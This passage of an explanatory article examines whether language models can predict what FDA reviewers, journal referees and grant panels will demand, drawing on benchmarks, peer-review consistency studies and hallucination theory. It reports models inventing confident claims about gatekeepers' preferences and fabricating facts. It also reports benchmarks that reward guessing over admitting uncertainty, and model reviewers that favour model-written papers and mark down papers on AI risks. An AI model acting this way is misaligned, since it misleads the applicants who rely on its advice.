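On the fifth question, by contrast, Shrestha is stricter than the models. A client is planning a study in which readers interpret medical images with the help of software that marks possible abnormalities. The client hopes the results will support a breakthrough designation, part of an FDA program for speeding up promising devices. Shrestha would require every reader to be board certified. The models preferred readers who are qualified and representative of the intended users. They would justify any uncertified readers in the protocol and ask FDA if in doubt. Innolitics estimates that if the readers' qualifications were challenged, the client would have to redo part of the study and lose six to nine months.

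The models' answer is close to FDA's advice. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the agency's guidance on this kind of software, recommends readers who represent the intended clinical users and asks applicants to describe the readers' qualifications. It also recommends sending the protocol to FDA for review before the study starts. The advice on selecting readers doesn't mention board certification. The guidance is written for 510(k) applications, the usual route for devices similar to ones already on the market, so it doesn't fully settle a question about a breakthrough designation.

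Shrestha could still be right about how reviewers react. But in its introduction to the same guidance, *2022 FDA Guidance* (2022), Innolitics reports that as of early 2024 it was still seeing "significant variability in FDA's expectations" for clinical studies of these devices. If reviewers vary that much, "every reader must be board certified" may be true of only some of them, and no single option would be correct.

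The models recommended calculating the number of test cases from a statistical plan, and FDA does ask for a statistical and clinical justification of the sample size. Shrestha would start with about 250 cases because past clearances suggest that a few hundred are usually enough. The guidance gives some support for starting small, since applicants don't need enough cases for statistical significance in every subgroup unless they make claims about those subgroups.

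The claim about past clearances is also easier to check than a claim about reviewers' motives, because FDA publishes documents on the devices it clears. Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* that models could extract many details from these documents, often with at least 80% accuracy. A count of test-set sizes in past clearances would be better evidence than a consultant's memory or a model's guess.

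### Disagreeing with an adviser is not the same as being wrong

A model can miss one of these questions by getting a written rule wrong, by misjudging what reviewers will accept, or by being less willing than Shrestha to risk a delay. Only the first two are errors about FDA, and the benchmark doesn't separate them from the third. Some of the answers marked wrong suggest asking FDA, which may be good advice for an applicant without 15 years of experience. Asking the agency is also the closest a model can come to abstaining, because the multiple-choice task has no "I don't know" option.

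Readers should also be careful because Innolitics sells the service that it says models can't replace, and its article ends with an invitation to book a call. Innolitics argues that a typical project involves about 390 high-stakes judgments, so even an adviser who is right 99.9% of the time would make at least one mistake in about a third of projects. The arithmetic is correct if errors are independent. However, the same standard would rule out most human advisers, and Innolitics gives no error rate for its own consultants.

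The benchmark does show that the models give similar advice, and that on many questions their advice differs from what one experienced practitioner would recommend. The five published examples suggest that following it could be expensive. Doing costly work that FDA never required is a harm, but we can't tell from these estimates how often it happens.

### Other tests of models on FDA tasks

Independent researchers have mostly tested whether models know FDA's rules or can read its documents. *Sino-US-DrugQA* (Fu, Chen and Lu, 2026) contains 11,444 multiple-choice questions based on US and Chinese regulations, mainly on drugs. Four recent models scored between 83% and 86%. They scored 4 to 9 percentage points lower on questions comparing the two countries' rules than on questions about only one country's. The best unmodified model in Innolitics' test scored lower on strategy than these models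 did on written rules, but the two tests differ too much to measure how much harder judgment is.

FDA assessors helped design *FDARxBench* (Xiong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a set of 17,223 questions about drug labels. A typical question is how food affects absorption of the drug Zorvolex. On questions that a single section of the label could answer, the models averaged 22% correct without the label, about 53% with the whole label and nearly 80% with just the relevant passage. An applicant who pastes in a long FDA document should therefore point the model to the right section if possible.

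Xiong and colleagues also included 3,935 questions that the label could not answer. The leading models declined almost all of them, but they also declined too many questions that the label did answer. By contrast, models almost never abstained on the British government questions in the last section. A model given a document can check whether the answer is there, but an applicant who asks what FDA's reviewers prefer usually has no such document to supply.

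Applicants may also ask a model whether their paperwork meets a requirement. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) tested whether the answer stays the same when the question is repeated. Suzuki works for a Tokyo company and built a system designed to always give the same answer. For comparison, Suzuki sent 70 requests to seven commercial models, each through two different services, five times a day on two days. Each request combined FDA documents about a blood glucose meter with one requirement, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine".

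Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and service changed at least one verdict. One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. On the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. An applicant who asks once won't know that a second try might have produced the opposite verdict. Suzuki measured only consistency, so a model that never changed its answer could still have been wrong every time.

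Tests on narrower tasks give mixed results. *LLM based Knowledge Graph Approach to Automating Medical Device Regulatory Compliance* (2026) describes a purpose-built system that assigned 120 devices to FDA's risk classes with 89.1% accuracy, measured against an expert's labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Performance in FDA Regulatory Science*, three older models extracted facts from FDA's drug reviews with 37% to 67% accuracy, and hallucination was their most common error. Neither test covers what FDA will demand beyond its written rules.

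### FDA's rejection letters as an answer key

FDA's actual decisions would make a better answer key than a consultant's opinion. The simplest thing to score is whether the agency approves a product. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) includes a worked forecast for one drug, zilurgisertib, made two days before FDA's target date:

1. The AI system started from the year's approval rate on decision day, about 85%.
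2. After adjusting for the particular application, it put approval at 62%, rejection at 34% and an extension at 4%.
3. FDA had not yet announced anything. The system judged this silence a little less likely if approval was coming (0.85) than if rejection was (0.95).
4. Multiplying the probabilities by these figures and rescaling them to add up to 100% gave approval 59%, rejection 36% and an extension 5%.

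Researchers could score many of a model's forecasts of FDA approval against the agency's announcements. Even a good record would show only that the model can predict approval, and an applicant also needs to know what the FDA will object to.

For drugs, FDA now publishes some of that information. When it decides not to approve an application in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter describing the specific deficiencies, according to FDA's *Complete Response Letters* database. FDA published more than 200 of these letters in July 2025 and later promised to release new ones promptly. It paused publication in April 2026 and resumed in July. The database held 458 letters by mid-August, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA complete response letters dataset*.

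A researcher could give a model the public facts about an application, ask which deficiencies FDA will find, and compare the answer with the letter. Letters issued after the model's training would be best, because the model couldn't have memorised them. No one appears to have published such a test. It would be a real improvement on one consultant's key, but it would have several limits:

- The letters concern drugs and biological products, so they can't settle Innolitics' questions about devices.
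- A model that predicted every possible objection would catch most of the real ones. The test would also need approved applications, to count false alarms.
- The letters record what FDA found lacking. They don't reveal which studies a company could safely have skipped.
- The letters are not a representative sample. As Eglovitch (2025) reported in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*, the first batch covered only products that FDA later approved.
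- FDA can redact parts of the letters, and the minutes of its meetings with companies remain private, as BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* points out.

### Building codes, app stores and certifiers

The available tests outside FDA also concern written requirements. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation in the Hong Kong AEC Industry* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code for buildings. Most of the commercial models scored between 80% and 90% on 400 multiple-choice questions. Architects and fire engineers then rated written answers from four of the models, and the average accuracy ratings were only about 57 to 65 out of 100. An answer with fabricated content received 30 points on this scale.

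Qiu and colleagues also dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the expert raters differed widely over the models' answers, even though two experts had approved each question and its reference answer, and everyone was working from the same published code. Innolitics' questions aren't based on such a code, and only one expert supplied the answers, so other consultants could well reject many of those answers.

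There appears to be no published test of whether models can predict app store rejections. *Risks & Benefits of LLMs & GenAI for Platform Integrity, Healthcare Diagnostics* (2025), a survey, proposes that stores use models in their own reviews and have them explain rejections to developers. This proposal is not evidence about the advice models give applicants.

The closest test for certifiers is *ReCon* (2026), in which eight small models acted as lead auditor. They judged an organisation's policies against the 93 controls of ISO/IEC 27002, an information security standard. The best model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on compliant and non-compliant cases, was 75%. Guessing would score 50%, and half of the models scored below 60%. Larger models might do much better, but comparing documents with a standard doesn't test whether a model can predict what a particular certifier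 will insist on.

*An Approach for a Supporting Multi-LLM System for Automated Certification* (2026) proposes using several models together to assist with certification under IT-Grundschutz, a German security standard. Its example is a fictional company, so the models' output can't be compared with a real certifier's decision.

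## Can models tell what referees and grant panels want?

Models can predict somewhat better than chance which papers journals and conferences will accept. They seem to do this largely by judging the papers, so this skill gives them little basis for claims about what referees like or dislike. Human referees also disagree about the same work so often that a confident claim about what "reviewers" will say is probably wrong about some of them.

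### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisit the first experiment, which they ran as chairs in 2014. They randomly divided the reviewers into two groups, which reviewed the chosen papers independently.

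Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger version from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They assigned each chosen paper twice the usual number of reviewers and two area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision. They then split these people at random into two committees, each with its own copy of the paper. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed.

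| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated papers | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from a lottery | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and the 23.0% disagreement rate includes these as agreements. The two committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers they both decided on.

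The lottery row shows what would happen if both committees accepted their usual share of papers but picked them at random. The real committees agreed more often than that, but the 2021 figure is closer to the lottery than to full agreement. About half of the accepted papers got in only because of which committee reviewed them.

Some of these disagreements were narrow. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one that might move up or down, and if we count those cases as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. The organisers later showed area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of answers the chairs called the paper borderline, in 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they preferred the other committee's. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

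Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a score other reviewers would share. They split each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After they removed leniency, about half of the remaining variation was opinion that the other reviewers did not share. An adviser, human or machine, who knew a paper's shared quality perfectly could therefore explain only about half of the variation in a single reviewer's adjusted score.

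*The Review Lottery* (2026) is a statistical study of reviews at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. It simulated pairs of committees with three reviewers per paper. The simulated pairs disagreed about as often as the real ones did in 2021, so ordinary differences between reviewers may be enough to explain the result.

### What disagreement does to "reviewers will object to this"

Suppose a model warns an author that reviewers will raise ethical concerns about her paper, and its evidence is that a full NeurIPS committee has already read the paper and flagged it for an ethics review. That is better evidence than a real adviser could hope for. How likely is a second committee to flag the paper too?

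In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. The second committee would therefore agree in about 3 of 23 cases, and the warning would be wrong about 87% of the time.

The first committee's flag is still useful evidence. Committees flagged only about 2.5% of the duplicated papers, so an earlier flag makes a second one roughly five times as likely. An adviser could honestly tell the author that she has perhaps a 13% chance of a second flag. Telling her "Reviewers will object to this" presents that risk as a near-certainty. A model that has seen no earlier review has no basis even for the 13% estimate.

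Ethics flags are a hard case, because reviewers were unsure which papers to flag. But ordinary criticisms seldom repeat either. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems in each ICLR review and match them across reviews of the same paper. Reviews for the 2026 conference raised about 7.2 problems each, and two reviews of one paper had on average 0.61 problems in common. A problem in one review thus had about an 8% chance of appearing in any particular other review. (A reviewer who doesn't mention a problem may still agree that it is one, so this understates agreement in opinion.)

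Disagreement among reviewers limits claims about a single decision more than claims about averages. If every NIH reviewer marked down applications with a fourth aim by a tenth of a point, the effect could show up across thousands of scores, but nobody would notice it in one panel. "Reviewers dislike a fourth aim" would then be true on average but almost useless to the biologist from the first section.

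### Grant reviewers and the same NIH applications

The best-known result on grants is bleaker than the NeurIPS ones. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement on the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal.

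The reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a score. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, Pier says that each reviewer scored consistently, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. So even if all three of the biologist's reviewers counted the fourth aim as a weakness, one could mark her down a lot for it and another hardly at all.

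Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that readers have taken this result too far. They focus on inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. Pier and colleagues had 83 ratings and estimated a reliability of 0, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14. But NIH had funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were comparing only strong proposals. If the applications hardly differ in quality, most of the variation in scores must come from the reviewers.

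Erosheva and colleagues tested this with applications of every quality, including 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had sent to three reviewers each. Reliability was above 0.6 over the full range of quality. When they kept only the top-rated applications, reliability estimates of exactly zero became quite likely.

The figure of 0.6 seems to describe an average of several reviewers' scores. *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, a shorter paper on the same 72 applications, puts the reliability of one reviewer's score at about 0.37. The standard formula for averaging three such scores gives 3 × 0.37 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.37), or about 0.64. The 0.37 figure is more relevant to an applicant who asks what "a reviewer" will think.

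Reviewers can tell weak applications from strong ones fairly well, but at recent NIH success rates, many of the hard decisions are between strong applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was fundable in 81–82% of poorer cases, but in only 33–35% of top-scoring ones. Chance explains part of that gap, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will usually agree on rejections even if they choose at random.

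Discussion increases agreement within a panel but not between panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. A panel may partly decide what it wants during the meeting, in which case nobody could have told the applicant beforehand.

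Larger and more recent data are less extreme. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications at four Norwegian funders. The reliability of the reviewers' average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so even an applicant who knew the panel's members might not be able to predict much of that variation.

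Agreement between reviewers can also be high. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, expert reviewers' independent assessments in this European Union fellowship programme agreed closely with each other and with the score the reviewers later settled on together. A claim about what reviewers want may therefore be reasonable for one funder but not for another, and that difference is lost when a model's claim is about "grant reviewers" in general.

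### Predicting publication in finance journals

Researchers can test a model against real decisions if the model scores papers before anyone knows the outcome. Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, did this with finance papers from seven 2024 conference programmes. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data ended before the first of these meetings. In a three-sentence prompt, they asked it to review each paper for a finance journal and to score originality, significance, correctness and exposition (clarity of writing), along with an overall score out of 100. They ran each paper through four separate sessions and averaged the results.

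Within two years, 18 of 276 papers (6.5%) had appeared in the top three finance journals. A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to be among them, after adjusting for the authors' standing.

In absolute terms, 44% is a gain of 2.9 percentage points in the higher-scoring paper's chance of appearing in these journals, from 6.5% to about 9.4%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 18 successes, and the true gain could plausibly be anything from under half a point to more than five points. Memory of the outcomes probably doesn't explain the gain, because the model's responses gave the publication status as unknown for 90% of the papers, even when the authors' names were shown.

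The model's scores for correctness and exposition predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. This is a problem for anyone who wants advice on referees' tastes, because whether an idea is new or important is much more a matter of judgement than whether an analysis holds up.

Lu and colleagues then gave the model a published guide for referees to read first. According to the guide, most submitted papers are correct, and the decision often depends on how important the contribution is. The originality and significance scores still did not predict publication, and the overall score no longer did either. The model had a documented account of what referees value but could not identify the papers that had it. An applicant could likewise have a well-grounded claim about what a panel wants and be unable to tell whether a proposal meets it.

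The researchers found the same split with GPT-5, a newer model, and conclude that it too can judge whether a paper is right but not whether it matters. Their data don't quite settle this, because GPT-5's significance score had a positive but uncertain association with publication, and the plausible range includes an effect as large as that of its correctness score. The pattern also appeared in 41 accounting papers, but only five of those reached a top journal. All of the papers had already passed a conference's selection, which makes prediction harder for any model. The researchers didn't test any models from 2026.

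### How model reviewers differ from human ones

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) ran a similar test with newer models, using 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 on matched topics. The conference had rejected a third of them, accepted a third as posters and accepted a third as oral presentations, which it reserves for very few papers. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed every paper without web access.

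All three models tended to rate accepted papers higher than rejected ones. The paper's test statistics allow a rough estimate of the gap, although they fit a sample of 150 papers better than the stated 300. If the sample was 150, GPT-5.4 rated a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 79% of the time, Claude 75% and Gemini 69%, with ties counted as half. The figure for human ratings was about 92%, but the conference used those ratings to make its decisions, so the comparison is unfair to the models.

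None of the models gave oral papers significantly higher ratings than posters, while the human reviewers clearly did. This resembles the finance result. The models' ratings reflected broad quality but not whatever makes reviewers and chairs consider a good paper outstanding.

Models also criticised missing comparisons with baselines (the existing methods that a new one should beat) more often than human reviewers did, while human reviewers more often raised computing costs. If a model predicts reviewers' objections from what it would write in its own review, it will probably warn too much about baselines and too little about computing costs. However, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez compared how common each type of complaint was overall, and did not check whether a model and a human found the same fault in the same paper.

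Models may also prefer text that resembles their own. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 human-written ICLR submissions with 100 papers that a model wrote on the same topics. The model's papers contained predicted results instead of real experiments, and the study capped their claimed improvements at the size of those in the matching human papers. In a later revision of the study, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as reviewers.

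All three model reviewers gave the model-written papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, which raised the simulated acceptance rate by 9 to 24 percentage points. But human judges who did not know who wrote each paper preferred the human paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the model's in 33.3%. These percentages are based on only 30 judgements of 15 pairs, and the researchers had picked the pairs in which the model reviewers favoured the model-written paper most. The results therefore show that strong model preferences can differ from human ones, but not how often they do.

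Having a model polish 40% of the text also raised the average score of human-written papers from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the acceptance threshold of 6. But papers about the risks and failures of AI systems scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than other papers with the same human scores. An author who tests such a paper on a model could easily mistake the model's lower score for the field's opinion.

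These model reviewers could often tell accepted papers from rejected ones. On 100 other submissions, GPT-5.5 did so with 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But the set left out papers with middling human scores, so the hardest cases were missing.

### Why a good forecast need not reveal a preference

A structural engineer who has never met a town's planning committee can predict that it will reject a building that would collapse, because the engineer and the committee both respond to the same defect. The engineer could be right every time and still not know whether the committee likes flat roofs.

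Models that review papers may be in the same position. Lu and colleagues asked the model to judge the paper, and their prompt didn't require any knowledge of editors. If a model scores papers lower for flaws in the analysis that referees often notice too, its scores will predict decisions, even if everything it says about referees' habits is made up.

A claim about what referees prefer also needs a different kind of evidence, which comes from changing one feature of a paper and keeping the rest the same. "Referees reward clear writing" implies that the same research would do better if it were written more clearly. The link between exposition scores and publication doesn't establish that, because careful writers may also be careful researchers.

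Lu and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Huber and others (2022), who sent reviewers the same finance manuscript under different names. 65% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw only an unknown author's name, compared with 23% when they saw only a Nobel laureate's. The experiment supports the behavioural claim that referees go easier on famous authors, at least for reviewers like these and a paper like this one.

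The same method can reveal a model's preferences. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, identical papers under invented authors from four real universities. In every field tested, the model scored papers attributed to the two less prestigious universities lower on quality. Human referees may share this bias, but the evidence for that comes from experiments on humans. A model's reaction to a paper is evidence about referees only to the extent that someone has checked that the two match.

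### Does a good track record count as evidence?

Some readers will object that this standard is too strict. We trust an experienced editor who says "they won't like this" even if she can't explain how she knows, because she has usually been right. If a model's predictions are right often enough, that record is a reason to believe its next prediction, however the model produces it.

The finance results give some support to the claim that a paper with a higher correctness score has better odds than a similar paper with a lower one. Even that modest information could help, because authors are poor judges of their own chances. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that authors at NeurIPS 2021 typically gave their papers about a 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26%.

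A model's record of predicting decisions doesn't show that it can predict objections, though, still less explain them. There is a little evidence on objections. Lu and colleagues cite Liang and others (2024), who found that GPT-4's comments overlapped with a human reviewer's about as much as two human reviewers' comments overlap with each other. This suggests that a model that has read the whole paper has roughly as good a basis for saying "a reviewer might raise this" as a colleague who has read it. Human reviewers seldom repeat each other, so the finding doesn't justify saying that a reviewer "will" raise it.

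None of this shows whether a model is right when it says "reviewers dislike proposals with more than three aims". No one has checked how often models are right about claims like this, and a model can make them without reading any proposal. The editor is easier to trust because she has seen many submissions and what became of them. A model could earn similar trust if someone tested it on proposals that differ only in the number of aims and its predictions matched real panels' scores.

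### The missing evidence on grant panels

All of these tests of models used research papers, so they are weak evidence about grants. Models seem to be best at checking whether a finished analysis supports its conclusion. A grant proposal describes work that nobody has done yet, so a model has to judge whether the plan is feasible and worth funding. Models may well do worse on grants than on papers, though that is an inference.

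Grant panels are also harder to study. ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Erosheva and colleagues explain that US federal agencies have resisted releasing unsuccessful applications, which is one reason studies often cover only funded proposals. A model's developers would face the same shortage of public examples. The model was presumably trained on thousands of conference reviews and very few panel critiques, yet it can describe both kinds of reviewer equally fluently.

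With its applicants' permission, a funder could test a model against its panels' critiques, much as a researcher could use the FDA's rejection letters. The funder would also need a second human panel to review the same applications for comparison. Without that comparison, a model that matched 15% of the first panel's criticisms would look useless, even though the second panel might have matched no more than that.

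### When reviewers use models too

Many reviewers now use the same models applicants consult. Lu and colleagues cite a detector that classified about 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Bans have limited effect. At ICML, another large machine learning conference, 22.5% of reviewers who were barred from using AI models in 2026 admitted to using one.

Reviews of the same paper have also become more alike. Gusev measures overlap as the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list. This overlap rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027, whose reviews became public in November 2026. The chance that a problem in one review also appears in a particular other review rose from about 8% to 15%. A third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12 a year earlier, although reviews did not get shorter.

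Models are probably part of the reason. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 points more when a detector flagged both as AI-written or AI-edited than when it flagged neither. To check whether similar wording just made problems easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite older human reviews without changing their criticisms. This raised overlap by less than one point, so style explains only part of the gap.

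Still, unflagged reviews also became more alike, with overlap rising from 10.8% to 14.5%. That may reflect AI use that the detector missed, or something else. Reviewers who choose to use a model may also differ from those who don't, so the comparison can't prove that the models caused the overlap. A language model did the matching, and Gusev checked the matches against other models, not people.

If reviewers let a model draft their criticisms, an applicant's model may predict them better simply because it would have written much the same review. A claim like "Reviewers will ask for more baselines" could come true for that reason alone, but the model would have no better grounds for making it than before unless it had information about how reviewers were using such tools. Even at the 2027 level, most of the problems in one review did not appear in the next.

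Such changes can also make evidence about reviewers outdated, as NIH's new review framework may have done. Gusev cites work by Ghosh and others (2026), who found that the share of weaknesses drawn from a paper's appendix rose from 11.3% to 27.6% in sampled ICLR reviews between the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Decisions may be changing less than the comments. In a randomised trial at ICML 2026, reviewers allowed limited use of models wrote slightly longer reviews than those under a ban, but scores and decisions barely differed.

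## Why do models invent these claims?

Models probably invent claims about what gatekeepers want mainly because the text they learn from is full of confident advice, and because little in their training rewards them for admitting that a claim has no basis. They get fees and deadlines wrong for a partly different reason, which is that many of those facts are too rare in the training text for them to learn. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation on birthdays, trivia questions and summaries of medical research. Those tests didn't involve claims about what gatekeepers want, so it is an inference that the same causes apply.

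### Tips are public and decisions are private

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage that developers call pretraining. What it picks up about NIH reviewers depends on what people have published about them. Anyone can post grant tips, and consultants have a commercial reason to. Few failed applications or panel critiques are public, so a model has probably met the tip about three aims many times, and met data on how four-aim applications fared rarely or never. (Developers seldom publish their training text, so outsiders can't count.)

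Applicants' own stories also come mostly from winners. Someone who wins a grant with three tidy aims may write a post crediting the aims, while people who used the same format and lost seldom write anything. A model trained only on the winners' accounts can't learn that the advice made no difference. And if fifty blogs copy a tip from one another, it appears fifty times in the training data, although it still rests on one person's impression.

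Kalai and colleagues list errors in training text as one cause of hallucination. They cite studies in which models repeated popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and they note that later training removes some of these errors. This training may work less well on folklore about what regulators, journals and grant panels want, because a developer can look up whether a conspiracy theory is false but not whether grant reviewers object to a fourth aim in a proposal.

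### Recognising a true statement and producing one

Bad training text can't be the whole story. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their argument that appeared in Nature, prove that pretraining would push a model towards hallucination even if every statement in the training text were true. The proof connects generating statements with a simpler task, classifying them as valid or not:

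1. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into valid ones and errors.
2. Set a classification test. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model as the classifier. If the model gives a statement a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, label it valid. Otherwise label it an error.
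4. A model that hardly ever generates errors must give them very little probability, so it would do well on this test. If it does badly, it must also be generating errors.

The result is a minimum error rate for any pretrained model:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of errors) − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it labels valid and those statements' actual share of the training text. It is a weak measure of calibration, and pretraining tends to make it small.

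Suppose, for example, that the model has to state a person's birthday, which it has never seen. One date is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no evidence for any particular date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. It labels nothing valid, so δ is zero. The minimum error rate is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random would be wrong 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

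In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Facts that appear only once

An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing can predict how often a model will face a question like that. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala applied the idea to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later papers extended it to models that answer questions and can abstain.

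Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then roughly 20% of new birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about that share of the questions. The errors will be about people missing from the text, since a model could in principle memorise a birthday from a single mention.

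The exact bound is lower than 20%, because Kalai and colleagues subtract three terms from that figure: δ, 2 ÷ (number of wrong answers per question), and (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7% for a million birthday statements and 18.0% for 100 million.

Fees and filing addresses fit this account well. Kalai and colleagues give facts in town meeting notes as an example of what may appear only once, and a small county's permit fee is a similar fact. National capitals, by contrast, come up constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. Results from CIVI, the test of search agents on official web pages, fit the same pattern, with lower accuracy on local rules.

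Several assumptions limit what follows from the bound, however:

- **No pattern in the answers.** Each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others. Fees are often round numbers and may be similar in neighbouring counties, so a model could guess them better than it guesses birthdays.
- **No errors in the training text.** Last year's fee often stays online, so a real model should do worse than the bound implies.
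- **Users ask about things as often as the training text mentions them.** The authors concede that this is unrealistic. An applicant asks about her own county, however obscure it is.
- **The model is calibrated and has had only pretraining.** A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, so hallucination is not inevitable for every system.

Rarity also doesn't explain some famous hallucinations. Models have often invented references, even though published articles tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

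The bound is almost no help with a claim like "reviewers dislike a fourth aim". If the question is whether they do or don't, there is only one wrong answer, so the first allowance is 2 and the minimum error rate falls below zero. A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions, but it requires exactly one correct option, and nobody has established which option is correct here. By analogy, it still seems right that a model that can't tell true claims about reviewers from false ones will probably produce some of each, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

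Kalai and colleagues point out that their first bound still holds if "hallucination" means a statement with no grounding in the training data. By that definition, a tip that a model copied from an advice column in its training data is not a hallucination. But the applicant needs evidence about reviewers, and the column may contain none.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further and compare versions of it on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds 0.1 points on average.

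A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and abstaining still scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints it as 2, which is a slip.) A guess that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% the expected score is 0.2, and it should answer.

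Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last row applies the 3-point penalty to their results, although neither model had been told of any penalty:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Average score, no penalty | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average score, 3-point penalty | −2.10 | −0.46 |

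o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it was wrong more than three times as often. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its accuracy was lower in the first run because it declined to answer so often.

The researchers reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might earn 3 or 4 and a fair answer with some hallucinations 5 or 6. In one experiment, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro answer each question twice and abstain if the answers conflicted. It made fewer errors, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who cares about such scores therefore has a reason to reject improvements like this one.

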